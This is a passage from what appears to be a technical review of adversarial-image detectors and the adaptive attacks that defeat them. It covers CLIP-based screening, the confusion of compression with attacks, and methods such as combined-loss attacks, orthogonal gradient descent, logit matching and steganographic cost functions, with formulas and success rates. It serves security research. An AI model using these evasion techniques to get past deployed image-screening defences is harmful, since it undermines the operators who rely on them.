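The adapted detector had an average AUC of 0.877, compared with 0.840 for a new detector trained from scratch. These averages cover three datasets, three changes of classifier, four attacks and five amounts of training data. The adapted detector's advantage was largest when the replacement classifier came from a different family of networks (0.850 against 0.781). With only 1% of the training data, the detector trained from scratch did better (0.789 against 0.764). All the classifiers were convolutional networks working on 32-by-32 images.

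Reusing the detector without adaptation gave an AUC of 0.299, well below chance. But the attackers in this study also tried to lower the detector's score. A useless detector should have an AUC near 0.5, and lowering the scores of adversarial images will reduce it further. The result shows that direct reuse is unsafe, but the detector would probably do better against an attacker who ignores it.

### Captions in place of attack examples

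A detector that never reads the classifier's activations doesn't need adapting in this way. Krakover, Levi and colleagues (2026) built one called A⁴D in *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP*. It uses CLIP, a network that turns pictures and captions into vectors (lists of numbers) that point in similar directions when a caption fits a picture. A⁴D compares each picture with ten captions such as "An image with noise" and "An image with corrupted pixels".

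Two hundred clean images supply the usual similarity to each caption and its spread, which A⁴D uses to standardise the ten similarities of a new picture into a list ũ. The suspicion score is

s = ũ · v₁

where v₁ is the first principal component, the direction in which the standardised similarities of the clean images vary most. Screening takes about nine milliseconds per picture. The table gives the AUC on Tiny-ImageNet, a collection with 200 classes, for attacks on four classifiers. PGD, AutoAttack and Square, a black-box attack, had a budget of 8/255.

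| Attack | Wide-ResNet | ResNet34 | DeiT-Small | ConvNeXt-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.997 | 0.980 | 0.982 | 0.954 |
| AutoAttack | 0.998 | 0.968 | 0.984 | 0.979 |
| Square | 0.936 | 0.956 | 0.978 | 0.982 |
| CW | 0.780 | 0.863 | 0.773 | 0.628 |
| DeepFool | 0.776 | 0.856 | 0.786 | 0.635 |

Krakover and colleagues attribute the weak results on CW and DeepFool to the shape of the perturbations, which follow object edges, while those of the other attacks look more like noise. The results also depend on the protected classifier, even though A⁴D does not use it, because the same attack produces different patterns on different networks.

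A detector tested for comparison measures how far an image's activations lie from those typical of each class. With tuning for each attack, its AUC against PGD on ResNet34 was 0.915. Without that tuning, the AUC fell to 0.131, meaning the detector usually ranked PGD images as less suspicious than clean ones.

Krakover and colleagues call A⁴D "zero-shot", meaning that it needs no attack examples, but this slightly overstates its independence from them. The formula uses no adversarial images, but the researchers chose the captions by hand according to how well they performed on a validation set, and small differences in wording mattered. The caption "A noisy image" was useless against every attack. They also used attacked images to choose how to combine the ten similarities. The validation results for DeiT-Small are identical to those in the main results, so the figures for the other three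 classifiers are better evidence of transfer.

### Compression, resizing and camera noise

Several of A⁴D's captions could also describe an ordinary photo that is grainy or badly compressed. Clean images go through many kinds of processing before they reach a service, and much of it changes the pixel statistics that detectors use.

Steganalysts call this problem cover-source mismatch. *Detection of Classifier Inconsistencies in Image Steganalysis* (2019) lists a different camera, resolution, compression, zoom or filter as possible causes. According to *Blind Data Adaptation to tackle Covariate Shift in Operational Steganalysis* (2024), detectors trained on carefully prepared collections fail on real pictures from unknown sources. SPAM and SRM probably have the same weakness when they are used to screen for adversarial images.

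Resizing is one way this can happen. In the earlier example, an attack turned the pixel values 100, 101, 102, 102 into 102, 99, 104, 100. Halving either row by averaging neighbouring pairs gives 100.5 and 102, so resizing removes both the attack and its trace. But the step between neighbours in the clean row grows from at most 1 to 1.5, because each new pixel covers more of the scene. Shrinking a clean photograph can therefore increase the differences between neighbouring pixels, as many attacks do.

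Grosse and colleagues found that two ordinary changes to MNIST digits, mirroring and subsampling, raised their batch statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy, more than an FGSM attack with ε = 0.07 did. The statistic was 0.105 for unaltered digits, 0.281 for FGSM images, 0.306 for mirrored digits and 2.159 for subsampled digits.

JPEG compression is a particular problem because it is so common. *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (2026) studies a detector that looks for instability in the responses of several deepfake detectors. In a control experiment on twenty real images, resaving them as JPEGs produced almost the same pattern as an attack, with cosine similarities of 0.964 at quality 70 and 0.952 at quality 80 (1 is a perfect match). Adding noise produced less similar patterns, with scores of 0.890 for weak Gaussian noise,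 0.682 for strong Gaussian noise and 0.642 for Poisson noise, which resembles the random variation in a camera's light readings. On a deployment test set of 24,404 images, the detector rejected nearly all real pictures with low JPEG quality.

*Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) reports 96.4% accuracy for its detector under Gaussian noise and concludes that harmless corruptions do not set it off. A test with noise alone is not enough to establish this, because the deepfake experiment shows that a detector can tolerate noise and still mistake compression for an attack. Detectors of AI-generated pictures have similar trouble. In *REALIS* (2026), many of them came close to random guessing after post-processing, and mixed recompression, blur and camera-like shot noise were among the most damaging changes.

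Compression can also help the defender by removing the attack. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025) tested whether black-box attacks survive the JPEG compression that pictures commonly undergo on upload. Very few images made by the SimBA and SimBA-DCT attacks still worked after compression, but most of those made by ECLIPSE lost little of their effect.

In *A Statistical Method for Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Attack Detection with Compressive Sensing Comparison*, Wimalasuriya and Tragoudas (2025) train a second copy of the classifier on compressed images. Their detector rejects an image if the two copies disagree too much about how it relates to the known classes. On CIFAR-10 images attacked by FGSM, the original classifier was 62.7% accurate, while the copy was 81.6% accurate on compressed versions of them. They report detection rates of at least 97% for seven attacks, without training on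 any of them.

Those rates are less impressive than they look. Wimalasuriya and Tragoudas set the threshold so that every clean image passed, so their false-positive rate of zero does not show what the rate would be on new images. Their 100% detection rate for FGSM on CIFAR-10 also includes the many attacked images that the classifier still labelled correctly.

A defender can reduce the mismatch by calibrating the detector on pictures that have gone through the service's own resizing and compression. In steganalysis, *Tackle CSM in JPEG Steganalysis with Data Adaptation* (2026) uses a small unlabelled sample of the pictures under examination to build training data that resembles them. A screening service would have plenty of such pictures, though an attacker could have supplied some of them.

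## Attacks designed against trained and boundary-measuring detectors

An attacker who knows about the detector must make the classifier assign a wrong label and keep the detector's suspicion score below the threshold. In most of the tests so far, the attacker tried only to cause the wrong label. An attacker who also has the detector's parameters can compute how the suspicion score responds to each pixel, just as for the classifier's outputs, and use this to search for a perturbation that meets both conditions.

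Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, set terms for testing a defence against an attacker who adapts. The attacker designs the attack after the defender has fixed every detail of the defence, and is restricted only by the threat model, which is the attacker's budget and knowledge that the defender claims to withstand. If the defender then changes the defence, the attacker may adapt again. They compare this final attack to evaluating a model on test data.

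### One classifier with an extra class

When Carlini and Wagner re-tested ten detectors in 2017, they combined the two conditions into one. Grosse and colleagues' classifier already had an extra class for adversarial images, so an attacker could run CW on it directly and aim for one of the ordinary wrong classes. Gong's and Metzen's detectors are separate networks. For these, Carlini and Wagner joined the classifier and the detector into a function G with N + 1 outputs, where N is the number of ordinary classes:

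G(x)ᵢ = Z(x)ᵢ for i = 1, …, N

G(x)ₙ₊₁ = (D(x) + 1) · max{Z(x)ⱼ : j ≤ N}, with n = N

D(x) is the detector's logit, which is positive if the detector classifies x as adversarial and negative if it doesn't. Suppose the classifier's highest logit is 8, for "gibbon". If D(x) is 0.5, G's extra output is 12, which is higher than 8, so G labels the image "adversarial". If D(x) is −0.25, the extra output is 6, so G labels the image "gibbon". An image that G labels "gibbon" has therefore fooled the classifier and passed the detector, and the attacker can run CW on G as if it were an ordinary classifier.

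The form of G matters because no single value of CW's balancing constant c works well if the loss varies by several orders of magnitude during the search. Carlini and Wagner therefore built G from logits, which vary much less than probabilities, and kept it mostly linear.

The attack succeeded every time against Grosse's and Gong's detectors. On MNIST, the average L2 norm of the change to an image was 2.05 without a detector, 2.26 with Grosse's and 2.31 with Gong's, an increase of roughly 10%. On CIFAR-10, these two detectors raised the average by less than 5%, while Metzen's raised it by 34%, from 0.169 to 0.227. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, each value typically changed by about 1.0 brightness steps out of 255 with Metzen's detector, instead of 0.8 without it. The attacked images still looked identical to the originals.

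Grosse's and Gong's detectors caught about 98% of CW images on MNIST when the attacker did not try to evade them. The detectors had learned a real difference between those images and clean ones, but an attacker could remove it by changing the image about 10% more.

Simpler detectors in the study did no better. One blurs the image with a 3-by-3 average before classifying it, which stopped 80% of low-confidence CW images from an unaware attacker. But blurring is equivalent to adding a layer at the front of the network, and when Carlini and Wagner attacked the network with that layer included, fooling it required no larger a change to the image. Against the principal-component detector, which had relied on MNIST's blank borders, they restricted the attack to the leading axes.

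A detector by Feinman and colleagues cost the attacker more on MNIST. It estimates how densely the training images of the predicted class surround the picture, using the activations of the classifier's last hidden layer. Carlini and Wagner added a penalty for low density:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · (ℓ(x′) + ℓ₂(x′)), where ℓ₂(x′) = max(−log K(x′) − m, 0)

K(x′) is the estimated density and m is the median of −log K over the training images. The penalty disappears once x′ lies in a denser region than half of the training images. The average change rose to 3.81, nearly twice the figure without the detector, and people could begin to notice it. On CIFAR-10 the detector did not work even against an attacker unaware of it, because 80% of adversarial images had a higher estimated density than the clean images they came from.

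### Attackers without the detector's parameters

Keeping the detector's parameters secret would help only if attacks on a similar detector failed on the real one. To test this, Carlini and Wagner split the training data in half and trained the attacker's substitute on one half and the real defence on the other.

With Grosse's detector, 98% of the images made for the substitute also worked on the real defence. The changes to the images had an average L2 norm of 5.3, more than twice what a fully informed attacker needed. Most of the increase came from not knowing the classifier's parameters. The detector added little, since the same transfer test on an unprotected classifier also succeeded 98% of the time, with a norm of 5.1. The results for Gong's detector were the same.

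For Metzen's detector, the attacker knew the classifier but did not have the detector. Low-confidence images transferred 84% of the time, and high-confidence images 98% of the time, with a further 28% increase in the size of the change to the image. Against Feinman's density detector, an attacker with a separate 5% of the training data did as well as a fully informed one. Secrecy therefore gave these detectors little protection, although in every case the attacker knew the type of detector and had data much like the defender's.

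### When a failed attack says little about the detector

Feinman and colleagues also proposed a detector based on dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units in the network. The detector classifies a picture about 30 times with different units switched off and measures how much the answers vary:

U(x) = average of ‖F_r(x)‖² − ‖average of F_r(x)‖²

F_r(x) is the list of class probabilities in run r. If every run gives (1, 0) in a two-class problem, U is 0. If half the runs give (1, 0) and half give (0, 1), the first term is 1, the second is 0.5 and U is 0.5. The detector rejects a picture if U exceeds a threshold.

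This detector caught 75% of CW images on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 when the attacker did not account for it. Carlini and Wagner first attacked it with the same kind of combined function G, replacing the detector's logit with U minus the threshold. The detector still caught 60% of the images, which could have been mistaken for evidence that it resists informed attackers.

The attack was at fault because U depends on probabilities instead of logits, so its scale varies too much for any constant c to work. Carlini and Wagner then dropped U from the objective and averaged the ordinary CW loss over several fixed copies of the network, each with different units switched off. If all the copies confidently predict the target label, their outputs hardly vary, so U is small anyway. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

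Even so, Carlini and Wagner considered this the only one of the ten detectors that was "not completely broken". The average change to an image rose from 2.05 to 3.68 on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 it rose to 1.1, about five times the usual amount, though still invisible. The attacker has to fool many random versions of the network at once, which is nearly as hard as fooling a network with unknown parameters. Carlini and Wagner saw randomisation as the most promising direction for further work.

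### Wasted perturbation

Most later attacks on detectors used a weighted sum of two losses. If L(x′) measures how far the classifier is from giving the target label and g(x′) is the suspicion score, shifted so that the detector accepts x′ when g is negative, the attacker minimises

L(x′) + λ · g(x′)

within the perturbation budget. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses*, by Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), identifies a flaw in this approach. Once the detector accepts the image, lowering g further gains the attacker nothing, but it still lowers the sum. The search can end with an image that the detector finds perfectly innocent and the classifier still labels correctly. Bryniarski and colleagues call this perturbation waste: the attacker has spent part of the budget on a condition already met while the other remains unmet.

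A better choice of λ may help, but the attacker doesn't know the right value in advance. The right value may also change during the search, so that no single value works throughout.

Their first remedy, selective gradient descent, works on one condition at a time. The steps follow the gradient of L until the classifier gives the target label, and then follow the gradient of g. If a step on g brings back the old label, the next step returns to L.

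This can go back and forth without getting anywhere, because the two gradients often point in nearly opposite directions. Orthogonal gradient descent therefore removes from each step the part that would affect the other condition. With a = ∇L and b = ∇g, a step on the classifier follows

a − (a·b / ‖b‖²) b

instead of a. Take a picture with only two pixels, with a = (2, 1) and b = (−2, 1). Moving against a lowers L but raises g, since a·b = −3. The formula gives (0.8, 1.6), which is at right angles to b. A small step against this direction still lowers L, though more slowly, and leaves g almost unchanged. Steps on the detector use the same formula with a and b exchanged.

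Bryniarski and colleagues tested both methods on three detectors for CIFAR-10. The first uses honeypots, which are patterns of small squares that the defender plants during training to push the classifier strongly toward a particular label. An attacker following gradients tends to rediscover these patterns, and the detector rejects images whose activations resemble those the patterns produce. The second, dense-layer analysis, trains a classifier on the activations of the protected network's dense layers. The third, the sensitivity inconsistency detector, compares the protected network with a second classifier whose boundary is slightly different.

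The table gives the share of attacks that produced the target label and passed the detector, at a 5% false-positive rate and a budget of 0.01 on the 0–1 scale.

| Detector | Original evaluation | Selective | Orthogonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | 2% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Dense-layer analysis | at most 13% | 83% | 37% |
| Sensitivity inconsistency | at most 9% | 91% | 93% |

At the more common budget of 8/255, both methods succeeded at least 99.6% of the time against all three detectors. Even with thresholds that reject half of all clean images, the better method succeeded 92% of the time against honeypots, 87% against dense-layer analysis and 98% against sensitivity inconsistency. The researchers who designed the honeypot and dense-layer detectors confirmed that the adversarial images worked.

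The contrast with the original evaluations is less direct evidence for the theory of wasted perturbation. The first column comes from the defenders' own tests, which for dense-layer analysis used five standard attacks, so part of the increase reflects the attacker's knowledge of the detector rather than the optimisation method. A weighted-sum attack on the same detectors would have separated the two effects, but the published comparison does not include one.

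Neither method is always better. The orthogonal attack did less than half as well as the selective one against dense-layer analysis at the smaller budget. Perhaps the gradients were so opposed that removing their shared part left little of each step. Bryniarski and colleagues discourage researchers from applying the attack blindly, because another detector may need a different approach.

### Detectors that test for noise and distance

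By 2020, most researchers who proposed a defence also tried to attack it. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examines thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences and presents stronger attacks on all of them, although their designers had already tested nearly all of them with adaptive attacks. Several of the defences reject suspicious inputs, including two that measure how an image responds to noise.

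Roth and colleagues' noise test rejects an image if another class z gains too much on the current label y when the defender adds noise η. Tramèr and colleagues rewrote that gain as two terms:

g(z) = average of [Z_z(x + η) − Z_y(x + η)] + [Z_y(x) − Z_z(x)]

The second term is the current label's lead without noise. PGD makes this lead abnormally large because it keeps increasing the classifier's confidence in the wrong label. CW stops just past the boundary, so the lead is small, but noise easily overturns the label and makes the first term large. The detector can therefore detect PGD through the second term and CW through the first. Roth and colleagues had tried a version of PGD that averages over noise, which reduces the first term but still lets the second grow.

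Tramèr and colleagues instead imitated a clean image. They picked a clean picture xₜ from another class and minimised

‖Z(x′) − Z(xₜ)‖₂²

so that x′ has the logits of an ordinary member of that class, with an ordinary lead. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where Roth and colleagues claimed a 71.4% detection rate, the test caught only 17% of these images with one type of noise and 10% with ten. When Tramèr and colleagues also averaged this objective over noise, the attack always fooled the classifier and the test caught none of the images, fewer than it would catch by rejecting clean ones by mistake. *Are Odds Really Odd?* had independently reported a very similar attack in 2019.

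The same idea defeated a more elaborate defence from 2019, a generative classifier that uses the features of a standard network and rejects images with unusual class probabilities. On CIFAR-10, an attacker who made an image's features match those of a clean image from another class succeeded every time. Any statistic computed from the matched features will look normal, so a detector that uses only those features could catch such an image only if the attacker failed to match them closely within the budget.

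Yu and colleagues' combination of a noise test and a step count seems to leave the attacker nowhere to go, either close to the boundary or far past it. Tramèr and colleagues found that there was usually a point in between. They made a confident adversarial image x′, drew a straight line from it to the clean image x and considered the points

x_α = αx′ + (1 − α)x, with α between 0 and 1

If a point resisted noise but needed too many steps, the attackers moved closer to the boundary. If it needed few steps but did not resist noise, they moved away from the boundary. If it failed both checks, they started again with a new x′. Repeatedly halving the interval in this way reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector rejected none of the images.

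The defenders' own attack tried to minimise four losses at once, and Tramèr and colleagues suspected that one of them dominated the others. They also noticed that the detector counted the steps of a non-standard version of PGD, which uses the gradient itself instead of its sign and can take very small steps when the classifier is confident. The detector would probably have worked better with the standard version, but they did not test this, so the result applies to the detector as released.

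One defence that Tramèr and colleagues attacked kept some of its accuracy. Yin and colleagues had trained a separate detector for each class on attacked images, then tested the whole system with an attack that raised the scores of all the detectors for wrong classes. Only the detector for the predicted class needed to accept the image, so the attack wasted budget on the others, a problem similar to one Bryniarski and colleagues later described. Tramèr and colleagues targeted one class at a time, which lowered robust accuracy with detection from 30% to 11% in one version of the defence and from 55% to 37% in another, at a 5% false-positive rate. More steps and restarts lowered it by only about one further point. These results weaken the claim made for the defence but do not show that its detectors were useless.

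### Combining weak detectors

A defender might hope that several weak detectors would be strong together, since an attacker would have to evade all of them with the same image. He, Wei and colleagues, in *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017), tested this with Gong's and Metzen's detectors and Feinman's density detector on CIFAR-10. The combination rejects an image if any of the three does, so its logit is the largest of theirs:

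D(x) = max{D₁(x), D₂(x), D₃(x)}

They put this D into Carlini and Wagner's function G and attacked it as before. The average L2 norm of the change rose 60%, from 0.11 without detectors to 0.18 with all three, but a typical pixel value still moved by less than one brightness step.

To explain why the combination added so little, He and colleagues attacked each detector separately and tried the images on the other two.

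| Attack designed against | Also fools Gong's | Also fools Metzen's | Also fools Feinman's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong's | – | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen's | 51% | – | 92% |
| Feinman's | 21% | 18% | – |

Feinman's detector added almost nothing to the other two, since images made to fool either of them nearly always fooled it as well. Gong's and Metzen's detectors overlapped less, and each still caught about half of the images made to fool the other. Transfer therefore explains only part of the result. The rest is that an attacker who optimises against all three detectors needs to change the image only slightly more.

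Combinations whose parts are meant to complement each other gave mixed results. *Feature Squeezing* compares the classifier's answers on the original picture, a copy with fewer colour levels and a smoothed copy. Reducing the colours removes small changes to many pixels, and smoothing removes large changes to a few. On MNIST, evading the full detector took an average L2 norm of 4.76, which is 23% more than defeating colour reduction alone (3.86) and more than three times the figure for an unprotected classifier (1.38). A norm of 4.76 moves a typical pixel value by about 43 of 255 steps and is above the 3.81 at which Carlini and Wagner had found that people begin to notice changes, although He et al. call the change very small.

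On CIFAR-10, the full detector appeared easier to evade than one of its parts: the changes needed to evade it had a norm of 0.601, against 0.945 for colour reduction alone. An image that evades the full detector should normally also evade colour reduction, so the attack on that part probably missed smaller changes that would have worked. Another defence combines a general digit classifier with specialists for the classes that attackers most often confuse. It raised the required change on MNIST by only 6%.

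He and colleagues conclude that combining weak defences does not automatically produce a strong one, though they allow that someone may still find a combination that works. Their experiments also don't account for how the detectors' false positives add up for the defender.

### From particular detectors to detectors in general

A successful attack shows that one detector fails with one set of parameters and at one budget, but it does not prove that every possible detector must fail. Carlini and Wagner conclude only that researchers so far know of no intrinsic property that separates adversarial images from ordinary ones. Tramèr and colleagues do not claim that the techniques they defeated have no merit, and allow that some versions may improve robustness.

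The record is still stronger evidence than a few hand-picked failures would be. Carlini and Wagner took the first seven papers that proposed detectors, and Tramèr and colleagues chose their thirteen defences before they knew whether the attacks would work. Researchers behind twelve of the thirteen confirmed the results. More recently, Vashagh and Razavi-Far used the scores of four common detectors to attack them and bypassed them 97% to 100% of the time, compared with 51% to 57% for a verifier trained on such attacks. A new detector that resembles the defeated ones is therefore likely to be defeated too.

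Tramèr and colleagues state an informal "no-free-lunch" theorem that for any given attack, someone can build a defence that stops it but is still not robust. A failed attack therefore proves little. For this reason, they warn against using their attacks as templates and argue that no automatic tool can replace an attack designed by hand for the specific defence.

*A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that trains only on clean images. It tries to reconstruct the classifier's intermediate activations from the final ones, and treats large errors concentrated in a few layers as a sign of attack. It also checks whether slight alterations to the picture change the classifier's answer unusually much. In a test on CIFAR-10 against the orthogonal attack, with a 5% false-positive rate, the detector and classifier together rejected or correctly labelled 75.4%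 of attacked images at a budget of 0.01, but only 33.7% at the larger budget of 8/255. These figures count only pictures that the classifier had labelled correctly before the attack.

For comparison, they list 62.6% for dense-layer analysis at the smaller budget. That is 100% minus the orthogonal attack's 37.4% success rate in Bryniarski and colleagues' experiment. The selective attack would have left only 17%. Testing with the orthogonal attack alone can therefore greatly overstate a detector's strength, and the new detector's 75.4% may be too high for the same reason.

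Yun and colleagues also designed an attack on their detector's own score, which lowered the system's robust accuracy at 8/255 from 33.7% to between 20.7% and 23.4%. The attack minimised a weighted sum, an approach that Bryniarski and colleagues had criticised, but it lowered accuracy more than the orthogonal method did. On successful PGD images, the gradient for fooling the classifier and the gradient for hiding the reconstruction errors pointed in largely opposite directions. This conflict makes evasion harder, but it did not prevent evasion for most images.

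The same attack was much less effective when Yun and colleagues put the detector on a hardened classifier, where robust accuracy was above 93%. Tramèr and colleagues had expected hardening to matter, because it is hard to give an image the logits of another class on an adversarially trained network. At a 25% false-positive rate, an older detector, BEYOND, improved from 19.5% to 93.2% with the same change, so much of the gain probably comes from the classifier. Yun and colleagues leave stronger attacks on their detector, including attacks with repeated restarts, to future work.

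## Attacks designed against pixel-dependence detectors

The attacks on trained detectors followed gradients through neural networks. Liu and colleagues argued that an attacker could not apply this method directly to their detector, an ensemble of linear discriminants that vote on SPAM or SRM features. They left the design of a working attack as an open problem.

The detector has no useful gradient. Suppose that, partway through an attack, two neighbouring pixels differ by 1.4. SPAM rounds this to 1. If the attacker raises the difference to 1.41, SPAM still rounds it to 1, so the gradient of the count is zero. At 1.5 the difference rounds to 2, and SPAM counts the pair in a different entry of its table. The majority vote also stays constant until one of the discriminants changes its output, so gradient descent almost never has a direction to follow.

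A missing gradient rules out only one way of searching for images that evade the detector, and it does not make such images rarer. The discriminants are a smaller obstacle than the counts. Each discriminant computes a weighted sum w·f of the features f, whose gradient with respect to the features is w, so an attacker can try to lower these sums instead of the number of votes. The attacker must still find out how the counts change with the pixels.

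### Measuring or smoothing the slope

One way to attack such a detector is to measure how its score responds to changes in individual pixels. Chen, Tondi and colleagues (2017) did this in *A gradient-based pixel-domain attack against SVM detection of global image manipulations*, a year before Liu and colleagues called the attack an open problem. They targeted support-vector machines that use SPAM features to recognise edited photographs. The attack changes one pixel by one step, records the change in the detector's score, and repeats this for every pixel. It then changes the most influential pixels in whole steps, so the result is a valid image file.

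The attack worked on detectors for three kinds of editing. It typically changed each pixel by 0.08 to 0.8 brightness steps, which corresponds to signal-to-noise ratios of 70 to 50 decibels. It also worked when the attacker had only a substitute detector trained on different data.

Measuring every pixel is slow, and a smooth approximation of the counts is much faster. In a study of detectors that use SPAM features to recognise edited photographs, Lorch, Schirrmacher and colleagues (2023) let each group of neighbouring pixels contribute a little to several entries of the table. The share that goes to entry t is

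exp(αmₜ) / Σᵢ exp(αmᵢ)

where mₜ is minus the distance between the observed values and the pattern that entry t counts. To take a single difference as an example, with α = 5 a difference of 1.4 adds about 0.73 to the count for 1 and 0.27 to the count for 2. At 1.41 the shares are 0.71 and 0.29, so the attacker can now tell which way to push. A large α imitates the real counts closely but makes the gradient vanish again, while a small α gives a useful gradient for a less accurate copy. Lorch and colleagues got the smallest changes to the image with α = 0.3.

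The attack leaves the detector unchanged. It computes the score from the exact counts and uses the smooth counts only to choose the next step. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner published this technique in 2018 for defences with unusable gradients.

### The attack on SPAM

Bryniarski and colleagues used a different approximation when they attacked Liu and colleagues' defence in 2021. SPAM counts how often a difference y is followed by a difference x. In the exact version each such pair adds 1 to the count. In theirs it adds the second difference divided by x. A second difference of exactly 2 still adds 1, but 2.1 adds 1.05, so the count now has a slope. (The published formula fails for x = 0, the most common difference in smooth areas, and the paper does not explain how the attack handles it.)

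They combined this with their orthogonal attack. On ImageNet, with a budget of 0.01 on the 0–1 scale (about 2.5 brightness steps), 98.8% of attacks produced the target label and passed the detector at a 5% false-positive rate. With a budget of 8/255, every attack succeeded.

With a threshold that rejects half of all clean images, the attack's success rate at the smaller budget was 54%. A detector that could no longer tell adversarial images from clean ones would give about this result, because it would reject about half of each, so the figure need not indicate partial resistance. The AUC was almost exactly 0.5, which is chance. Bryniarski and colleagues found it difficult to push an image's score below that of the clean original, although with three other detectors they had made most adversarial images score as less suspicious than a typical clean one.

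They compare the 98.8% with a success rate of 3% in the original evaluation, which overstates the contrast. Liu and colleagues tested only fixed attacks, and their SPAM detector missed 3% of FGSM images at a budget of 8 steps but 32% of CW images. Part of the rise therefore comes from choosing a weak baseline. The AUC is better evidence because it does not depend on that comparison.

### What the test left out

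In this experiment, Bryniarski and colleagues attacked a modified version of Liu and colleagues' detector, replacing its ensemble of discriminants with a three-layer neural network that takes SPAM features as input. Their formulas describe the simpler kind of SPAM, which relates each difference to one previous difference and yields 98 features, whereas Liu and colleagues used two previous differences and 686 features. Bryniarski and colleagues did not attack SRM, or the enhanced versions that give more weight to pixels an attack is likely to change.

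They justify the first substitution by arguing that the ensemble is not a fundamental part of the defence. That is reasonable if the question is whether SPAM features can separate adversarial images from clean ones. It is a less satisfactory reply to Liu and colleagues, whose security argument rested on the absence of a neural network, because the substitution reintroduced one. They also skip SRM on the grounds that its benefit over SPAM is marginal, which is a weaker justification because plain SRM had done far better than SPAM on CW images.

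Lorch and colleagues' results close part of this gap. They attacked a support-vector machine using 50 SPAM-type features, rather than a neural network, and rounded the image to whole pixel values after every step of the attack. All 100 rescaled photographs they altered passed as originals, with a root-mean-square change of 0.19 brightness levels, equivalent to changing about one pixel in 27 by a single level. A stricter threshold would not have stopped this attack. When the altered images had to score as well as the 90th percentile of genuine originals, 99 succeeded, and the change rose to 0.36 levels, equivalent to changing about one pixel in eight by a single level.

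These results give some support to Liu and colleagues' intuition. Lorch and colleagues also trained a standard convolutional network for the same task, and a change of only 0.04 steps was enough to fool it. Fooling the SPAM detector took a change nearly five times as large. Fooling three support-vector machines at once took a larger change still, between 0.26 and 0.48 steps depending on the threshold, and the attack still succeeded at least 99% of the time. All these changes are tiny, so the differences matter mainly when an attacker can alter the image only very slightly.

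The attackers in both forensic studies had an easier task than someone making adversarial images, because they had to fool only the detector and did not also have to make a second model misclassify the image. Bryniarski and colleagues' attack did both, but against the altered detector. Neither they nor Lorch and colleagues attacked SRM features or an ensemble of discriminants. The evidence on those components comes from attacks that do not need the detector's gradient.

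### Hiding the perturbation

Schöttle and colleagues concluded in 2018 that adversarial images may not withstand detection methods from steganalysis. But steganalysts developed those methods in a long contest with people who hide messages, and attackers can learn from how those people avoid detection. Bonnet and colleagues tried this in *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses*.

Steganographers assign a cost wᵢ(ℓ) to changing pixel i by ℓ steps, which estimates how much the change would help a detector. They then hide the message with the lowest total cost. Bonnet and colleagues first run an ordinary attack, PGD in its L2 form, and then choose whole-number changes ℓ that minimise

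Σᵢ wᵢ(ℓᵢ) + λL(ℓ)

where L is negative once the wrong label leads. A binary search looks for the smallest λ that keeps the image misclassified, so that hiding the change gets as much weight as possible.

One of their cost functions, MiPod, sets wᵢ(ℓ) = ℓ²/σᵢ², where σᵢ² is the estimated variance of the noise around the pixel. The best change, before rounding, is then

ℓᵢ = λgᵢσᵢ² / 2

Here gᵢ measures how strongly brightening pixel i pushes the classifier towards the wrong label. Suppose two pixels have the same gᵢ, but one is in clear sky with a variance of 1 and the other is in grass with a variance of 25. If λgᵢ/2 is 0.04, the formula gives 0.04 for the sky pixel, which rounds to no change, and 1 for the grass pixel. This concentrates the perturbation in textured areas, where a steganalyst has trouble predicting clean pixels. HILL, an older cost function, has a similar effect.

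A third method, GINA, also coordinates the changes. It works through twelve interleaved sets of pixels, four for each colour channel, and divides the penalty for a change by nine if nearby pixels have already been changed in the same direction. The attack can round each fractional value up or down, and a wider version can also go one step further in either direction.

The table gives detection rates at a 5% false-positive rate for attacks on a normally trained EfficientNet-b0. The colour version of SRM feeds a single linear discriminant. The size of the change is the average L2 norm on the 0–255 scale.

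| How the attacker chooses whole values | Size of change | Colour SRM | SRNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that keeps the wrong label | 84 | 81.2% | 93.3% |
| HILL | 93 | 74.8% | 86.1% |
| MiPod | 100 | 74.9% | 84.0% |
| GINA | 168 | 5.4% | 44.2% |
| GINA, wider version | 232 | 3.8% | 20.7% |

Moving the changes into textured areas helped the attacker only a little. When the changes to neighbouring pixels were coordinated, the colour SRM detector rejected adversarial images no more often than clean ones. SRM features record differences between neighbouring values, and these differences hardly change when the values change together. GINA also coordinates the changes across colour channels. The colour version probably outperformed ordinary SRM because it used the relation between those channels.

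This requires a larger perturbation. The wider version of GINA makes a root-mean-square change of 0.6 brightness steps, up from 0.2, though Bonnet and colleagues report that it remains invisible. The share of attacks that fooled both the classifier and SRNet rose from 5.9% to 69.9%. Against a version of EfficientNet also trained on adversarial images, the perturbations were slightly larger, but SRNet caught only 14.2% of them. Schöttle and colleagues had likewise found that attacks on a hardened digit classifier were harder to detect.

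This attack does not use the detector's parameters or output. The attacker needs only the classifier and a general idea of what steganalysts look for, so keeping the detector secret would not have helped. *Forensics Through Stega Glasses* also found steganographic perturbations effective against forensic detectors derived from steganalysis.

A defender also cannot rely on the file format to destroy a carefully arranged perturbation. *What if Adversarial Samples were Digital Images?* (Bonnet, Furon and Bas, 2020) introduced the method behind the first row of the table, which chooses whole-number values that keep the image misclassified. Their later paper, *Generating Adversarial Images in Quantized Domains* (2022), extends the method to JPEG files and reports that the conversion adds no distortion. The resulting JPEGs also challenge defences that rely on compression to remove attacks.

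### Retraining the detector

SRNet and the colour SRM detector had been trained only on FGSM images without steganographic costs, so the GINA images differed from their training data. A defender who knew about GINA would add such images to the training set. Bonnet and colleagues left that experiment to future work, so their 2020 results describe a defender who has not yet retrained. Steganographers have studied what happens after retraining.

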